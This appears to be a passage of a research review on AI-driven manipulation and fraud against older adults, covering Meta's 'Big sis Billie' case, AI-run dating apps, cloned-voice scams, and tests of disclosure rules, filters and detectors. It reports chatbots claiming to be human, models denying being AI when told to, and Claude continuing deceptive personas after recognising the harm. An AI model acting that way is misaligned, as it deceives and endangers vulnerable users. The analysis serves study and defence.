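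Two of the behaviours matter most for manipulation. Emotional dependence means turning to the AI for comfort. Emotional deference means letting it decide emotionally important questions, as when one man asked a chatbot whether he should keep contacting a woman he liked. Deference is closer to compliance, because a person who lets an AI settle such questions may also accept its advice about money.

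At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the chat histories, but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. As with ChatGPT, a few people sent most of these messages, with 61% coming from five chat histories. Dependence appeared in 16 histories and deference in 13. The researchers found harm in 12, most often negative emotions, and recorded no financial harm. Dependence often occurred alongside harm, partly because "dependency" was also on the list of harms.

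The team then tested whether LLMs could find the behaviours automatically. The researchers gave the models each message with up to five messages on either side, and compared the answers with labels agreed by human coders. They scored each detector by F1, which combines the share of flagged messages that are correct with the share of real cases found, and has a maximum of 1. The best detector scored 0.931 for deference and 0.784 for dependence. Detection met the researchers' standard for 12 of the 14 behaviours. The two exceptions were saying that one no longer needs to talk to other people, which had only five examples, and returning compulsively to the app, which had only one.

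These scores would be lower in real use. The researchers tried many combinations of model and instructions and chose the best using the same chats they reported results for. In their test sets, one message in five showed the behaviour, but in the full chats only about one in 146 showed deference. Suppose the deference detector found 93% of real cases in the test, and 93% of its flags were correct. At the same error rates, it would find 81 of the 87 real cases in the full chats but wrongly flag about 220 other messages, so only about a quarter of its flags would be correct. The true share could be higher, perhaps as high as two-thirds, because the test included disproportionately many difficult messages.

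A detector like this could still help if the response to a warning is gentle. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that when a user keeps deferring to an app, the app could ask what they think before giving advice. Asking this unnecessarily does little harm, whereas cutting someone off from a companion they value could do a lot.

The researchers also warn that companies could use the same signals to personalise their products or increase engagement. A list of the users who depend most on a character would help a safety team decide whom to protect, but it would be just as useful to a company deciding whom to charge more. Romance-baiting gangs similarly look for lonely people before spending weeks on them.

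## Case reports: a Meta chatbot, fake dating apps and cloned voices

Case reports can show that a harm is possible and what steps led to it, but not how often it happens, because journalists, companies and Senate committees pick striking cases. They also can't show which voice, picture or sentence swayed the victim, since nobody can rerun the events without it. The most informative details are usually the moments when the victim hesitated, checked or gave in.

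### A trip to meet "Big sis Billie"

Thongbue Wongbandue, whom friends called Bue, was a retired chef in Piscataway, New Jersey. A stroke in 2017 had ended his career. By early 2025, aged 76, he had bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife booked a dementia screening, but the first appointment was three months away. Apart from his family, his main social outlet was Facebook, where he messaged Thai friends late at night. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters report, reconstructs what happened from the chat transcript and interviews with his family.

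Bue had been messaging "Big sis Billie", a persona that Meta had created. The original 2023 version used the likeness of the model Kendall Jenner and offered advice as a supportive older sister. Meta deleted that version within a year but kept a variant with a different face and the same opening line.

Bue's first message was the letter "T", apparently a typing mistake. According to his daughter Julie, every reply from the chatbot after that was flirtatious. Bue called Billie his sister, invited her to visit him, and wrote that he had had a stroke and was confused. The chatbot asked whether he was hinting at more than a sisterly sleepover, and later said it had feelings for him. He suggested they wait and meet first. The chatbot offered to come to New Jersey that weekend, and when he said he could visit instead, it claimed to live 20 minutes away.

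Bue then asked repeatedly whether Billie was real. The chatbot replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" When he asked where Billie lived, the chatbot gave him a door code and an address in New York, 123 Main Street, Apartment 404. Americans often use 123 Main Street as a placeholder address on sample forms, but Bue believed it was real.

On 25 March 2025 he packed a bag. His wife feared that someone was luring him to the city to rob him. She hid his phone, and she and Julie tried to talk him out of going. His son called the police, who said they couldn't stop him but persuaded him to carry a tracking device. He left for the station at 8.45 in the evening, hurrying in the dark, and fell near a university car park about two miles away. He died of his injuries three days later. His family discovered who Billie was only when they looked through his phone the day after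 the fall.

### What might have kept him at home

Bue asked whether Billie was real just before he agreed to go, so he still had doubts that an honest answer could have strengthened. Julie thinks an honest answer would probably have deterred him. She may be right, although someone with his impairment might have forgotten the answer or not understood it. A participant in the seven-day texting trial also believed a false denial when she asked her partner whether he was using AI.

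The role of the address is easier to assess, because without it Bue would have had nowhere to go. If Meta had stopped its personas from inviting users to meet in person, he could have been protected even if he never understood that Billie was software. But he had raised the idea of a visit himself, so the chatbot would also have needed to turn him down.

Meta warned at the top of the chat that AI had generated the messages, but Billie's first few texts pushed the warning off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed under Billie's name in small type, next to a blue check mark that Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic. A user could easily take that mark as proof that Billie was a real person. Alison Lee, a former Meta researcher, told Horwitz that a chatbot seems more human when it appears among private messages, where people expect to find friends.

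The effect of the flirting is harder to judge. Bue never asked for a romance, and he had invited Billie to visit while he was still treating her as a sister, so he might have made the trip even if the persona had stayed sisterly. The exchange was all in writing, so it offers no evidence about voice. Bue set off after a conversation of only about a thousand words, whereas romance-baiting gangs spend weeks building trust.

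The fraud gangs also want their victims' money, whereas Meta had nothing to gain from Bue's journey. If Meta built the persona to keep him chatting, the persona led to a harm that nobody had planned.

### Meta's written rules

Horwitz obtained the internal rules that Meta's staff and contractors used to decide what its chatbots could say. The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages. It allowed romantic or sensual conversations with children. It also allowed a chatbot to recommend healing crystals for advanced colon cancer, on the grounds that no policy required information to be accurate. The rules placed no restriction on chatbots claiming to be real people or proposing to meet users, so Billie's messages to Bue seem to have been allowed.

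Meta removed the passages on romance with children after Reuters asked about them, and a spokesman, Andy Stone, called them erroneous. As of August 2025, the company had not changed the provisions that let chatbots give false information or role-play romance with adults. It declined to comment on Bue's death or to explain why its chatbots could claim to be real, but said that Big sis Billie was not Kendall Jenner and did not purport to be her.

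Four months after the death, a Reuters reporter tried several Meta personas. They still proposed themselves as love interests, suggested meetings and said they were real. Billie invited the reporter to a rooftop bar in Manhattan that exists, so a user who looked it up would have found some support for the story.

Two people familiar with meetings at Meta told Horwitz that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had scolded product managers because safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta had no comment on this. The two people's account suggests why the rules were loose, but it does not show that anyone at Meta considered how a chatbot's claim to be real might affect a confused user.

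*At Senate Aging Hearing, Kelly Highlights Legislation He Introduced to Protect Seniors*, from the Office of Senator Mark Kelly, describes a letter that Kelly and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand sent to Meta, OpenAI and X in July 2026, asking how they make their products safe for older adults. Kelly has also proposed a Senior Chatbot Protection Act, which would require chatbot and voice assistant providers to make clearer disclosures, according to Retirement Living's *Senate hearing exposes growing threat of AI-assisted fraud targeting seniors*.

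### Dating apps where most of the matches were AI

Billie carried a small AI label. A China-based studio, by contrast, advertised its dating apps as fully human, although about three in four of the profiles users saw were AI personas. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the studio used Claude, Anthropic's LLM, to build more than 20 apps and write the personas' messages.

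Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 personas talking with at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages, or roughly two every second. That is an average of up to 94 messages per user, which suggests that many people had long conversations, though a few heavy users may account for much of the total.

The studio divided the work between several AI models and paid workers:

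| Task | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Chatting as the AI personas | Claude |
| Live video calls and following users on social media | Paid workers |
| Suggesting replies for the workers to send | A small model from another company |
| Rating faces for attractiveness, and checking photos and voices | The same small model |
| Producing profile pictures | An image-editing model |
| Inventing "likes" and profile visitors | The apps' own software |

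The workers had their own profiles in the same feed. When a worker matched with a user, the small model offered three replies, and the worker tapped one. Tapping a reply stopped Claude from sending an automatic one, which suggests that Claude could also answer under a real worker's profile. A video call therefore proved that the person existed, but not that they had written the messages. Scam compounds use short video calls in the same way.

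The scam-compound insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed knew of no LLM that ran the whole trust-building stage. By April 2026, this studio had given most of the conversation to an LLM and was paying people mainly for what the LLM couldn't do. The case shows that a business can automate the friendly conversation for thousands of people at once. It doesn't show that an LLM could complete a romance-baiting fraud, because the apps didn't lead users into a large fake investment.

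### Paying to keep talking

Users had a limited allowance for matching and sending messages, and could buy in-app coins to refill it when it ran out. The studio earned money from the conversation itself, so it never had to suddenly ask for a large sum, which might alarm a user or a bank. *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (Sophia, 2026) reports a more conventional scheme that OpenAI found, in which a fake dating service pressed people to complete tasks that required large payments.

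The dating-app users thought they were paying for a chance to meet someone, and the invented likes and visitors gave them a false reason to keep spending. Users of openly artificial companion apps, by contrast, know they are paying to talk to software.

The studio told Claude never to disclose that the personas were automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to take each conversation through a fixed series of stages. Its software also tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot. This tracking implies that at least some users had doubts, although Anthropic writes that they had no way to tell the AI profiles from the human ones.

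If the studio had labelled the personas as AI, its apps would have been close to ordinary companion apps. Some people would still have paid, as they do for Replika. But the studio paid workers to make the personas seem human, so it evidently expected to lose customers if it told them the truth. It also hid parts of the apps, including links to outside payment companies, from Apple's and Google's reviewers.

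凤凰网's *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (2026), a Chinese news report, points out that Anthropic published no ages, sexes or sums lost, and that the findings come from Anthropic alone. It also compares the apps to a scam in which invented women keep men chatting and paying. We can't use the case as evidence that female personas make more money, because we don't know the sex of the personas or the users. Anthropic describes its published cases as notable examples, not typical misuse.

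### Role-play after a user discloses illness or distress

Claude stayed in character in nearly all the conversations Anthropic sampled. Anthropic says this happened because the studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money.

This explanation is only partly convincing. A legitimate companion app may also tell a model to stay in character, because its users have chosen to talk to a fictional person. But the studio's instructions to hide the automation and avoid video calls were signs that users might not know they were talking to a model.

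A lack of warning signs does not explain a small number of the sampled conversations, in which Claude identified the harm in its reasoning before replying but continued to reply as the invented person. Some of these users had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress.

Anthropic doesn't report how many users disclosed such things or what happened to those who did. Some people in distress may have found the replies comforting, and some may have put off contacting a friend or a doctor because someone who seemed to care was already listening. If Claude had dropped the persona, these users would have learned that they were talking to an AI and could have looked for help elsewhere. This safeguard would work even if the model couldn't tell an honest companion app from a fraudulent one, because a person in crisis needs accurate information in either case.

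### A call in a daughter's voice

Some criminals make phone calls using the voice of someone the victim already trusts. Deborah Del Mastro, a 64-year-old from Martinez, California, described such a call to a US Senate committee in July 2026. In her written statement, *The Worst Day of My Life* (Del Mastro, 2026), she recalls that a man phoned at 10.22 one morning in May, said he had her daughter, and asked whether she had panic attacks. Del Mastro then heard her daughter's voice, crying and apologising.

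The man said that he belonged to a Mexican drug cartel and that Del Mastro's daughter Sarah had witnessed a drug deal. He demanded $20,000 and threatened to kill Sarah or sell her for sex. He kept Del Mastro on the phone for the next five and a half hours, sending her from shop to shop to wire cash to Mexico. She sent $2,500 in two payments. Her husband, who joined her after she locked her keys in the car, sent another $1,700.

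About four hours into the call, she heard the voice again, sadly telling her "I love you". A second man then came on the line and made harsher threats, and her husband sent a final $1,200, bringing the total to $5,400. The caller said he had released Sarah outside a supermarket and told Del Mastro to phone her, and Sarah answered from work.

### How the voice and the urgency worked together

The voice made an unlikely story believable, and the urgency kept Del Mastro from checking it. She seems to have heard the voice only twice, and briefly. For the rest of the day, the caller relied on threats and repeated orders. He told her to keep her phone charged because she would never see Sarah again if they lost contact, which made her afraid to hang up and call her daughter.

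He also told her to stay silent in the shops and leave the line open so he could listen. According to Retirement Living, Paul Benda of the American Bankers Association told the senators that bank employees can often help when an older customer seems frightened, secretive or coached. The order to stay silent made it harder for a shop assistant to help her in the same way.

The question about panic attacks may also have helped the deception. It prepared Del Mastro to hear panic, so she would have had less reason to be suspicious if the voice didn't sound like Sarah's usual one. The clips were also brief. Quigley (2026), in *Bay Area mom out thousands after scammers use AI*, quotes Del Mastro as saying the callers "just cut it off". If the clips were recordings, a question only Sarah could answer might have exposed them.

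More than half the money came from Del Mastro's husband, who hadn't known what the call was about when she left home. Once she was convinced, he may have relied on her judgement as much as on anything he heard, so a cloned voice may need to fool only one member of a family.

Other parents avoided paying similar callers because they made contact with their child sooner. Trend Micro's *How Cybercriminals Can Perform Virtual Kidnapping Scams Using AI Voice Cloning Tools* describes a 2023 call to Jennifer DeStefano in Arizona, who heard what she took to be her 15-year-old daughter crying and pleading. The caller demanded $1 million, then $50,000, but DeStefano learned that her daughter was safe before she paid. *Prepared Testimony of Matthew F. Ferraro* (Ferraro, 2026) describes a Pennsylvania lawyer who nearly sent $9,000 in bail money in 2020 and stopped only when his real son phoned.

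In these cases, a familiar voice was not enough to get the money. The criminals kept Del Mastro from checking the story until after she had paid, which they did not manage with the other two. Three published cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that making relatives easier to reach would help even against a perfect voice clone. Del Mastro's family now share their locations through their phones.

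### Was it a clone?

Del Mastro's statement contains no forensic evidence that AI produced the voice and no mention of a recording that an expert could analyse. Police were still investigating when Quigley reported the case in May. None of the three family calls has technical confirmation that AI was used, which is unsurprising because few people record calls from unknown numbers and the criminals may be in another country.

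The voice could instead have belonged to a crying accomplice. Fear can make any voice sound unfamiliar, and a parent who has just heard that her daughter is in danger can't easily compare voices. Police described the DeStefano call as a common scam, and criminals can run it without AI. But Del Mastro heard the voice twice, hours apart, and told the senators that "It was absolutely her voice", according to IANS's *AI Scams Threaten Seniors* (2026). Erin West of the anti-scam group Operation Shamrock told Quigley that criminals can clone a voice from a few seconds of audio. A clone is plausible, but the only evidence for it is that one frightened listener recognized the voice.

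Surveys about cloned-voice calls have the same weakness. Ferraro cites one by Hiya, a company that sells call protection, in which 26% of people in the UK said they had received such a call in the previous year, and 35% of those said they had lost money. That would mean about one person in eleven lost money to a cloned voice within a year, which is hard to believe. Respondents had to judge for themselves whether a voice was fake, and listeners do this poorly even in experiments. Most of the scams concerned banking and finance, so the survey provides little evidence about scams that imitate relatives.

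### From a news story to a recorded incident

Uncertainty about a case can disappear as other people record it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1505* says scammers "reportedly" used AI to mimic Sarah. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a separate monitor with AI-generated summaries. One of them, *AI Voice Cloning Used in Fake Kidnapping Scam Leads to Financial Loss* (2026), presents the cloning as fact and as the direct cause of the loss. The witness list in the Senate Special Committee on Aging's *The AI Deception Machine* (2026) likewise calls Del Mastro a "Victim of AI-Enabled Scam".

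The monitor's entry on Bue is unreliable in a different way. OECD's *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot* gathers more than 30 articles about his death, each with an AI-generated explanation. Some present the death as a direct result of the chatbot's behaviour and others as an indirect one. A few describe a malfunction, although Meta's rules allowed a chatbot to claim that it was real. Another says Meta denied directly causing the death, but Horwitz reports that the company declined to comment on it.

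Thirty articles about one man reflect press attention and don't show how often chatbots endanger people. Complaints to the authorities are also a poor guide, since most victims never report their losses. Companies could make a better estimate by searching their own records. Anthropic counted the personas, users and messages on the dating apps, and Meta could search a sample of its chats for personas that claimed to be real or proposed a meeting. That search would miss what happened after a user closed the app, but it would help estimate how many people had received messages like those Bue received.

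## Tests of safeguards, and the rules that require them

The simplest safeguard against a persona like Big sis Billie is a model that admits to being an AI when someone asks. Companies can also label the chat, scan conversations for signs of fraud, or limit what a character may sell. Banks can slow down payments, and agencies can teach people to recognise scams. Researchers have tested some of these measures much more thoroughly than others. The most common legal requirement, a notice that the user is talking to an AI, had little effect in the best experiment on it.

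### Asking a chatbot whether it is human

Gressel and colleagues told three commercial LLMs (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7) to keep up a human persona and then asked them, in several plain ways, whether they were AI. None disclosed it in 100 attempts per model. This result shows how easily a developer can switch the safeguard off, but not how the models behave without such an instruction.

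*RealityTest* (2026), a larger test by the UK's AI Security Institute, examined both situations. The researchers asked 784 people from 49 countries what they would write or say to find out whether they were talking to an AI. They then put the most direct of these questions to 17 text models and 6 speech models playing roles such as a bank's customer-service agent or a companion.

With no instruction about disclosure, the text models admitted to being AI 8% to 92% of the time, depending on the model, and the speech models 10% to 57%. The rate rose from 13% for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 86% for its later GPT-5.1, so companies may be able to improve this behaviour a great deal. But Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 92% and the later, larger Claude Opus 4.6 only 66%, so we can't assume that models released since will do better.

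The researchers also gave different instructions to the three best text models and the three best speech models:

| Instruction to the model | Share of answers that admitted to being AI |
|---|---:|
| No role | 75–91% |
| A role, with nothing about disclosure | 52–78% |
| An order never to say it is an AI | 3–27% |

A fraudster would order the AI to deny being an AI, so a denial is no evidence that the speaker is human. The safeguard works better in products whose developers haven't tried to hide the AI.

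Many people would never hear a denial, because only 31% of the replies people suggested asked directly about AI. Direct questions were less common in dating scenarios, probably because they might offend a real match. There, people more often asked for something that might be hard for a machine, such as a video call. Scam compounds and the AI dating apps could both meet that request by putting a real person on camera.

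Giving a model a professional role can also make it less likely to mention that it is an AI. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) asked 16 open-weight models about their knowledge and expertise. The models acknowledged being AI in over 99% of answers under neutral instructions, but in only 36.2% when they played professionals. On the first question, the rate was 35.4% for a financial adviser and 3.8% for a neurosurgeon. The questions didn't ask directly whether the speaker was an AI, so failing to mention it is less alarming than denying it would be. But older people trusted "Doctor Li" more because of her invented medical training, and a model that describes such training as real could mislead them in the same way.

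In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) propose building honest answers into the model, through training or through a classifier that checks its replies. App developers can leave out a label, but would find it harder to remove behavior the model has learned. Under this proposal, a companion could still answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?", because that is a role it can play, but it would have to answer no to "Are you human?".

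The proposal would help most with commercial models, which scam workers already use. Criminals could switch to a downloadable model and retrain it to lie, though they might have to accept a weaker model or do more technical work.

### Labels, reminders and stated intent

A label can tell users that they are talking to an AI even if they don't ask. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether labels make people harder to persuade. In the study, 1,500 UK adults exchanged a few messages with a chatbot that argued for a government policy. One group saw no label, another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat, and a third saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its goal.

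Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 points with one. The researchers could rule out the label having an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Among people who saw the instructions, support rose by only 6.3 points.

The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of each group said afterwards they had talked to one, and almost 30% of the unlabelled group wrongly remembered seeing a label. Users of openly artificial companions also know they are talking to an AI, so a label would probably help them less than it would help someone deceived by a fake dating match.

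This experiment used the same chatbot in every group, unlike the eight-week study of hidden persuasion, so it is better evidence that revealing a persuader's purpose weakens its influence.

A companion app could similarly tell users when a character has instructions to sell a subscription. Such a notice might not halve sales, since the experiment measured political opinions after one short chat. The experiment's notice also revealed an order to conceal the goal, which would put most people on guard, so a milder notice might have less effect. Users may stop noticing a message they see every day, and a dishonest company could misstate its instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such notices to be binding and open to audit.

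Some laws require companies to remind users repeatedly during long conversations that they're talking to a chatbot. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes an opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who doubt that this will reduce attachment. They point out that people often become attached to a chatbot while knowing it's artificial. Some confide in it because it won't judge them or gossip, and confiding tends to deepen attachment, so a reminder could strengthen the bond.

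They also fear that reminders could hurt lonely users. Someone who feels that only a chatbot supports them may feel more alone when a notice reminds them that it isn't human. They warn that in the most extreme cases this could contribute to suicidal thoughts. They base this argument on related research, not on a trial of reminders, and they call for studies of when to send reminders and when to pause them. Those studies should include people with memory problems, who may need repeated notices more than other users.

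### Disclosure laws in New York, California and the European Union

New York's companion law applies to all users. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires a clear spoken or written notice at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the conversation continues. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* puts the maximum penalty at $15,000 a day.

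California's SB 243 requires a notice only if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025) points out that the law doesn't explain how to apply this test, and suggests that cautious companies may want to give the notice anyway. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee lists stronger duties towards users the company knows are minors.

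| Law | In force since | People covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York companion law | 5 November 2025 | All users | Notice at the start and every three hours; plan for responding to suicidal users |
| California SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | All users | Notice if the chatbot could mislead a reasonable person; plan for responding to suicidal users |
| California SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Known minors | AI notice; reminder every three hours to take a break; measures against sexual content |
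| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | All users | Inform people that they are interacting with an AI |

The "reasonable person" test could leave out the people who most need a notice. A company might argue that no reasonable person would believe Big sis Billie was a real woman, given the small "AI" under her name, but Bue did. Article 50 has a similar gap, because it exempts cases where a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that they were dealing with an AI.

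New York's rule avoids that problem, but it might not have saved Bue either. His conversation with Billie was short, so a three-hour reminder might never have appeared, and Meta already displayed a warning at the start. The rule also doesn't stop the character from contradicting the notice a few messages later.

Companies that break SB 243 face private lawsuits as well as public scrutiny. Companies covered by the law must also begin annual reporting on 1 July 2027, according to Bass, Berry & Sims. The Future of Privacy Forum says these reports go to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention and include how often a company referred users to crisis services. The reports may show whether companies are using their crisis plans, but they won't show whether the AI notices change anyone's behaviour.

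In September 2026, California's governor signed further bills that include limits on chatbot sessions. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) describes the bills as measures to protect children.

### Filters that check one message at a time

Companies can also look for fraud in the conversation itself. Gressel and colleagues tested three content filters, programs that check messages for harmful material. For ethical reasons they couldn't send real victims' chats to outside companies, so they had an LLM write 250 romance-baiting dialogues. Each one covered a week of friendly conversation, before any request for money. Experts on these scams reviewed 40% of the dialogues. The researchers ran the filters on every message and counted a dialogue as flagged if a filter flagged any part of it.

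| Type of dialogue | Flagged by Llama Guard 3 | Flagged by OpenAI's filter | Flagged by Google's Perspective |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Online shopping scam | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of the romance-baiting dialogues, but when the researchers read the flagged dialogues, they found that none of the filters had detected the scam. OpenAI's filter had, for example, mistaken an affectionate tease for harassment. Each dialogue had between 210 and 350 messages, so a filter that wrongly flagged only about one message in 1,300 would flag that many dialogues.

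Llama Guard detected tax scams well because they contain threats and urgent demands. A romance-baiting message such as "Did you eat lunch?" contains nothing objectionable, and a loving partner might send the same words. A filter strict enough to block it would also block most friendly conversation. OpenAI's filter and Perspective mainly screen for abusive or other harmful language, which explains why they missed all three kinds of scam.

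Even a better filter at an LLM company might never receive the request for money, because the gangs hand a trusting victim over to a senior specialist, who may write without the LLM. The company could then judge only the friendly part of the conversation.

### Following a whole conversation

Romance-baiting is easier to recognise from the order of events. Gressel and colleagues suggest looking for rapid intimacy followed by talk of money. A detector would also need to store the person's claims about their identity, check for contradictions, and flag attempts to move to another app or keep the relationship secret.

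*An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) presents a detector in which an LLM summarises the conversation after the first three messages, compares who the sender claims to be with who they seem to be, and sets a threat level. It updates the summary every five messages if it detects no threat and every two if the threat is high. This lets the system follow a long relationship without rereading every message.

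The detector caught all 83 romance frauds in one public collection. On a wider set of 278 conversations covering eight kinds of scam, it was right 97.8% of the time.

As with the detectors of emotional dependence, false alarms could still outnumber real cases in daily use. If one chat in 1,000 were a scam, a detector that wrongly flagged 2% of honest chats would raise about 20 false alarms for each scam it caught. People might learn to ignore the warnings or begin to suspect honest friends. A gentle warning would do less damage than blocking the conversation, but an infatuated victim could dismiss it more easily.

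Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification*, had GPT-4o sort 152 passages from Reddit into stages of romance fraud. It correctly identified the first request for money in only 8 of 28 cases (28.6%), but it labelled the other 20 as a later stage, in which the criminal asks for money again. A warning based on either label would have reached the user. The test included only passages about fraud, so it couldn't measure false alarms.

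A detector also needs to warn the victim before they pay. *PreScam* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) turned user reports into 11,573 scam conversations and tested whether models could predict how each would develop. Even strong LLMs were only moderately good at predicting the scammer's next move, and the models struggled to track how the risk grew from one message to the next. A detector's high score on completed conversations may therefore overstate how well it can warn victims in time.

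Warnings can make people more suspicious. In *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), an LLM that predicted the scammer's behaviour raised people's suspicion during simulated scams and kept it high. But people who are suspicious may still do what the scammer asks.

It is also unclear who would run such a detector. Romance-baiting gangs move their targets to encrypted apps, so the software would have to run on the target's device or receive copies of the chat. Adnan and colleagues used downloadable models to avoid sending private conversations to an AI company, but their main model has 671 billion parameters, far too many to run on a phone.

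Companion companies already have their users' conversations, so a lack of motive to check them is a bigger problem than a lack of access. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that companies respond to patterns of dependence instead of single messages, and take stronger measures as the risk grows. New York and California require companion companies to have plans for users who express suicidal thoughts, but neither law requires them to look for fraud or financial exploitation.

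### Limits on voices, claims, sales and payments

A company could give its assistant an audibly artificial voice. In the earlier customer-service experiment, listeners trusted a voice less when an added echo made it sound like a machine. But a mechanical voice could also reduce trust in good advice, and criminals would have no reason to use one. The evidence for a gender-neutral voice is even weaker, because the best comparison found no significant difference in trust. The disclosure laws in New York and California don't require either kind of voice.

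The case for stopping characters from claiming to be human is stronger, since Bue and the users of the AI dating apps relied on such false claims. California's BOT Act, in force since 2019, prohibits using a bot to deceive someone about its artificial identity to sell them something. The act would seem to cover the dating apps' AI personas if the apps had users in California. But the seller has to intend to deceive, so the act may not cover a character that invents a human life without anyone planning it.

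Limits on selling could help even users who know that the character is artificial. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes a Utah law that restricts product advertising by mental-health chatbots to their users. The law leaves out most companion apps, but a similar rule could stop a character from recommending upgrades to someone who has just confided in it.

A monthly spending limit would protect users no matter what persuaded them to pay. It would have helped the BIMOBIMO user who had to buy more messages each time she argued with her AI boyfriend. The apps could offer it as a setting that takes a day to change, so a user couldn't remove it in the middle of an argument. Researchers don't appear to have tested such a limit in companion apps, and it wouldn't prevent romance-baiting losses, which go through banks and cryptocurrency exchanges.

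A delay before a large payment gives the customer time to check a story. The evidence for this comes mostly from individual cases, such as the phishing volunteer whose bank had declined a payment in an earlier scam. A delay may help less in romance-baiting, because the victim has trusted the criminal for weeks and may still trust them the next day.

A trusted contact, someone the bank can call when a payment looks suspicious, could give the victim a second opinion. In the United States, the brokerage regulator FINRA requires firms to make reasonable efforts to get the name of such a contact. It also lets them put a temporary hold on suspicious withdrawals by customers aged 65 or over. These rules cover investment accounts, so they wouldn't have stopped Del Mastro from wiring cash from shops. Customers also need to choose the contact carefully, because many cases of elder financial exploitation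 involve relatives.

### A fraud simulation for older adults

Training could protect people on any app or phone, if they remember it. In *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a training program with 144 older adults in China. Everyone first read about common signs of fraud, with examples and advice. The researchers then randomly assigned them to four groups, three of which took part in simulated chats about money or health.

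| Group | Task after reading | People tested | Difference from control group (adjusted p-value) | People tested a month later |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Experiencer | Chatted with an LLM playing a scammer | 33 | 0.002 | 17 |
| Helper | Tried to talk an LLM "victim" out of a scam | 40 | below 0.001 | 31 |
| Observer | Read a scam conversation | 35 | 0.163 | 17 |
| Control | No further task | 36 | – | 19 |

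Afterwards, participants read new scam conversations and chose the warning signs they saw from a list of six. The helpers and experiencers did clearly better than the control group. The observers also scored higher on average, but the difference could be due to chance. Practice therefore seems to help more than reading alone.

Helpers may have learned more because they had to explain to someone else why the offer was a fraud. Deng and colleagues also cite an AARP field experiment in which people who advised others against telephone fraud became less susceptible themselves. Older people could also be easier to recruit for this kind of training, since it asks them to help someone and doesn't treat them as likely victims.

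A month later, the differences between the groups had disappeared. The effect of the training may have worn off, but only 84 people had usable follow-up results, and some groups had fewer than 20 members, so the researchers could easily have missed a lasting benefit. About three-quarters of the helpers returned, compared with roughly half of every other group, which makes the comparison less reliable. A short refresher every few weeks would be worth testing next.

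All the test conversations were scams, so the experiment doesn't show whether training would make people suspicious of honest strangers. It also used only written chats about finance and health, and someone who can spot a fake investment offer on a screen may still panic when they hear what sounds like their grandchild crying. The groups didn't differ reliably in how confident they felt about recognising fraud, so the training didn't seem to make people overconfident.

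US agencies offer voluntary courses, such as Money Smart for Older Adults. Deng and colleagues criticise such programs for relying on one-way teaching, with little chance to practise.

### Which rules protect older people

The US companion laws give older people no more protection than other adults. New York's law covers everyone equally, the strictest rules in California's SB 243 are for minors, and the bills that California passed in September 2026 are aimed at children. Senator Kelly's proposed Senior Chatbot Protection Act would add clearer disclosures, but the experiment on labels gives little reason to expect these to help much unless they also explain what the chatbot is trying to do.

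The EU AI Act deals with exploitation more directly. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It separately bans systems that do this by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age (old or young), disability, or social or economic situation.

Article 5 requires the harm to be significant, so it would be easier to apply to a companion that drained a confused man's savings than to one that sold him a $10 upgrade. A regulator would also have to show that the system had distorted his behaviour, which is difficult when he liked the character and wanted to pay. Experiments that compare purchases with and without a sales tactic could provide some of that evidence.

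Cloned voices in phone calls fall under different rules. In February 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls, so businesses generally need a person's consent before calling with one. The ruling protects people of all ages and makes it easier to punish mass calls, but criminals who fake kidnappings are unlikely to ask for consent.

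### Objections to restricting voices and personas

Many adults choose a companion because they want to forget for a while that it is software. They may reasonably object to a rule that interrupts the story or decides how their character should sound. Nguyen and colleagues agree that attachment to an AI isn't harmful in itself. Gausen and colleagues' proposal respects this choice better than constant reminders do, because the character says it is an AI only when the user sincerely asks. Developers would still have to decide how to handle a question that is part of the story, such as one human character asking another whether he is a robot.

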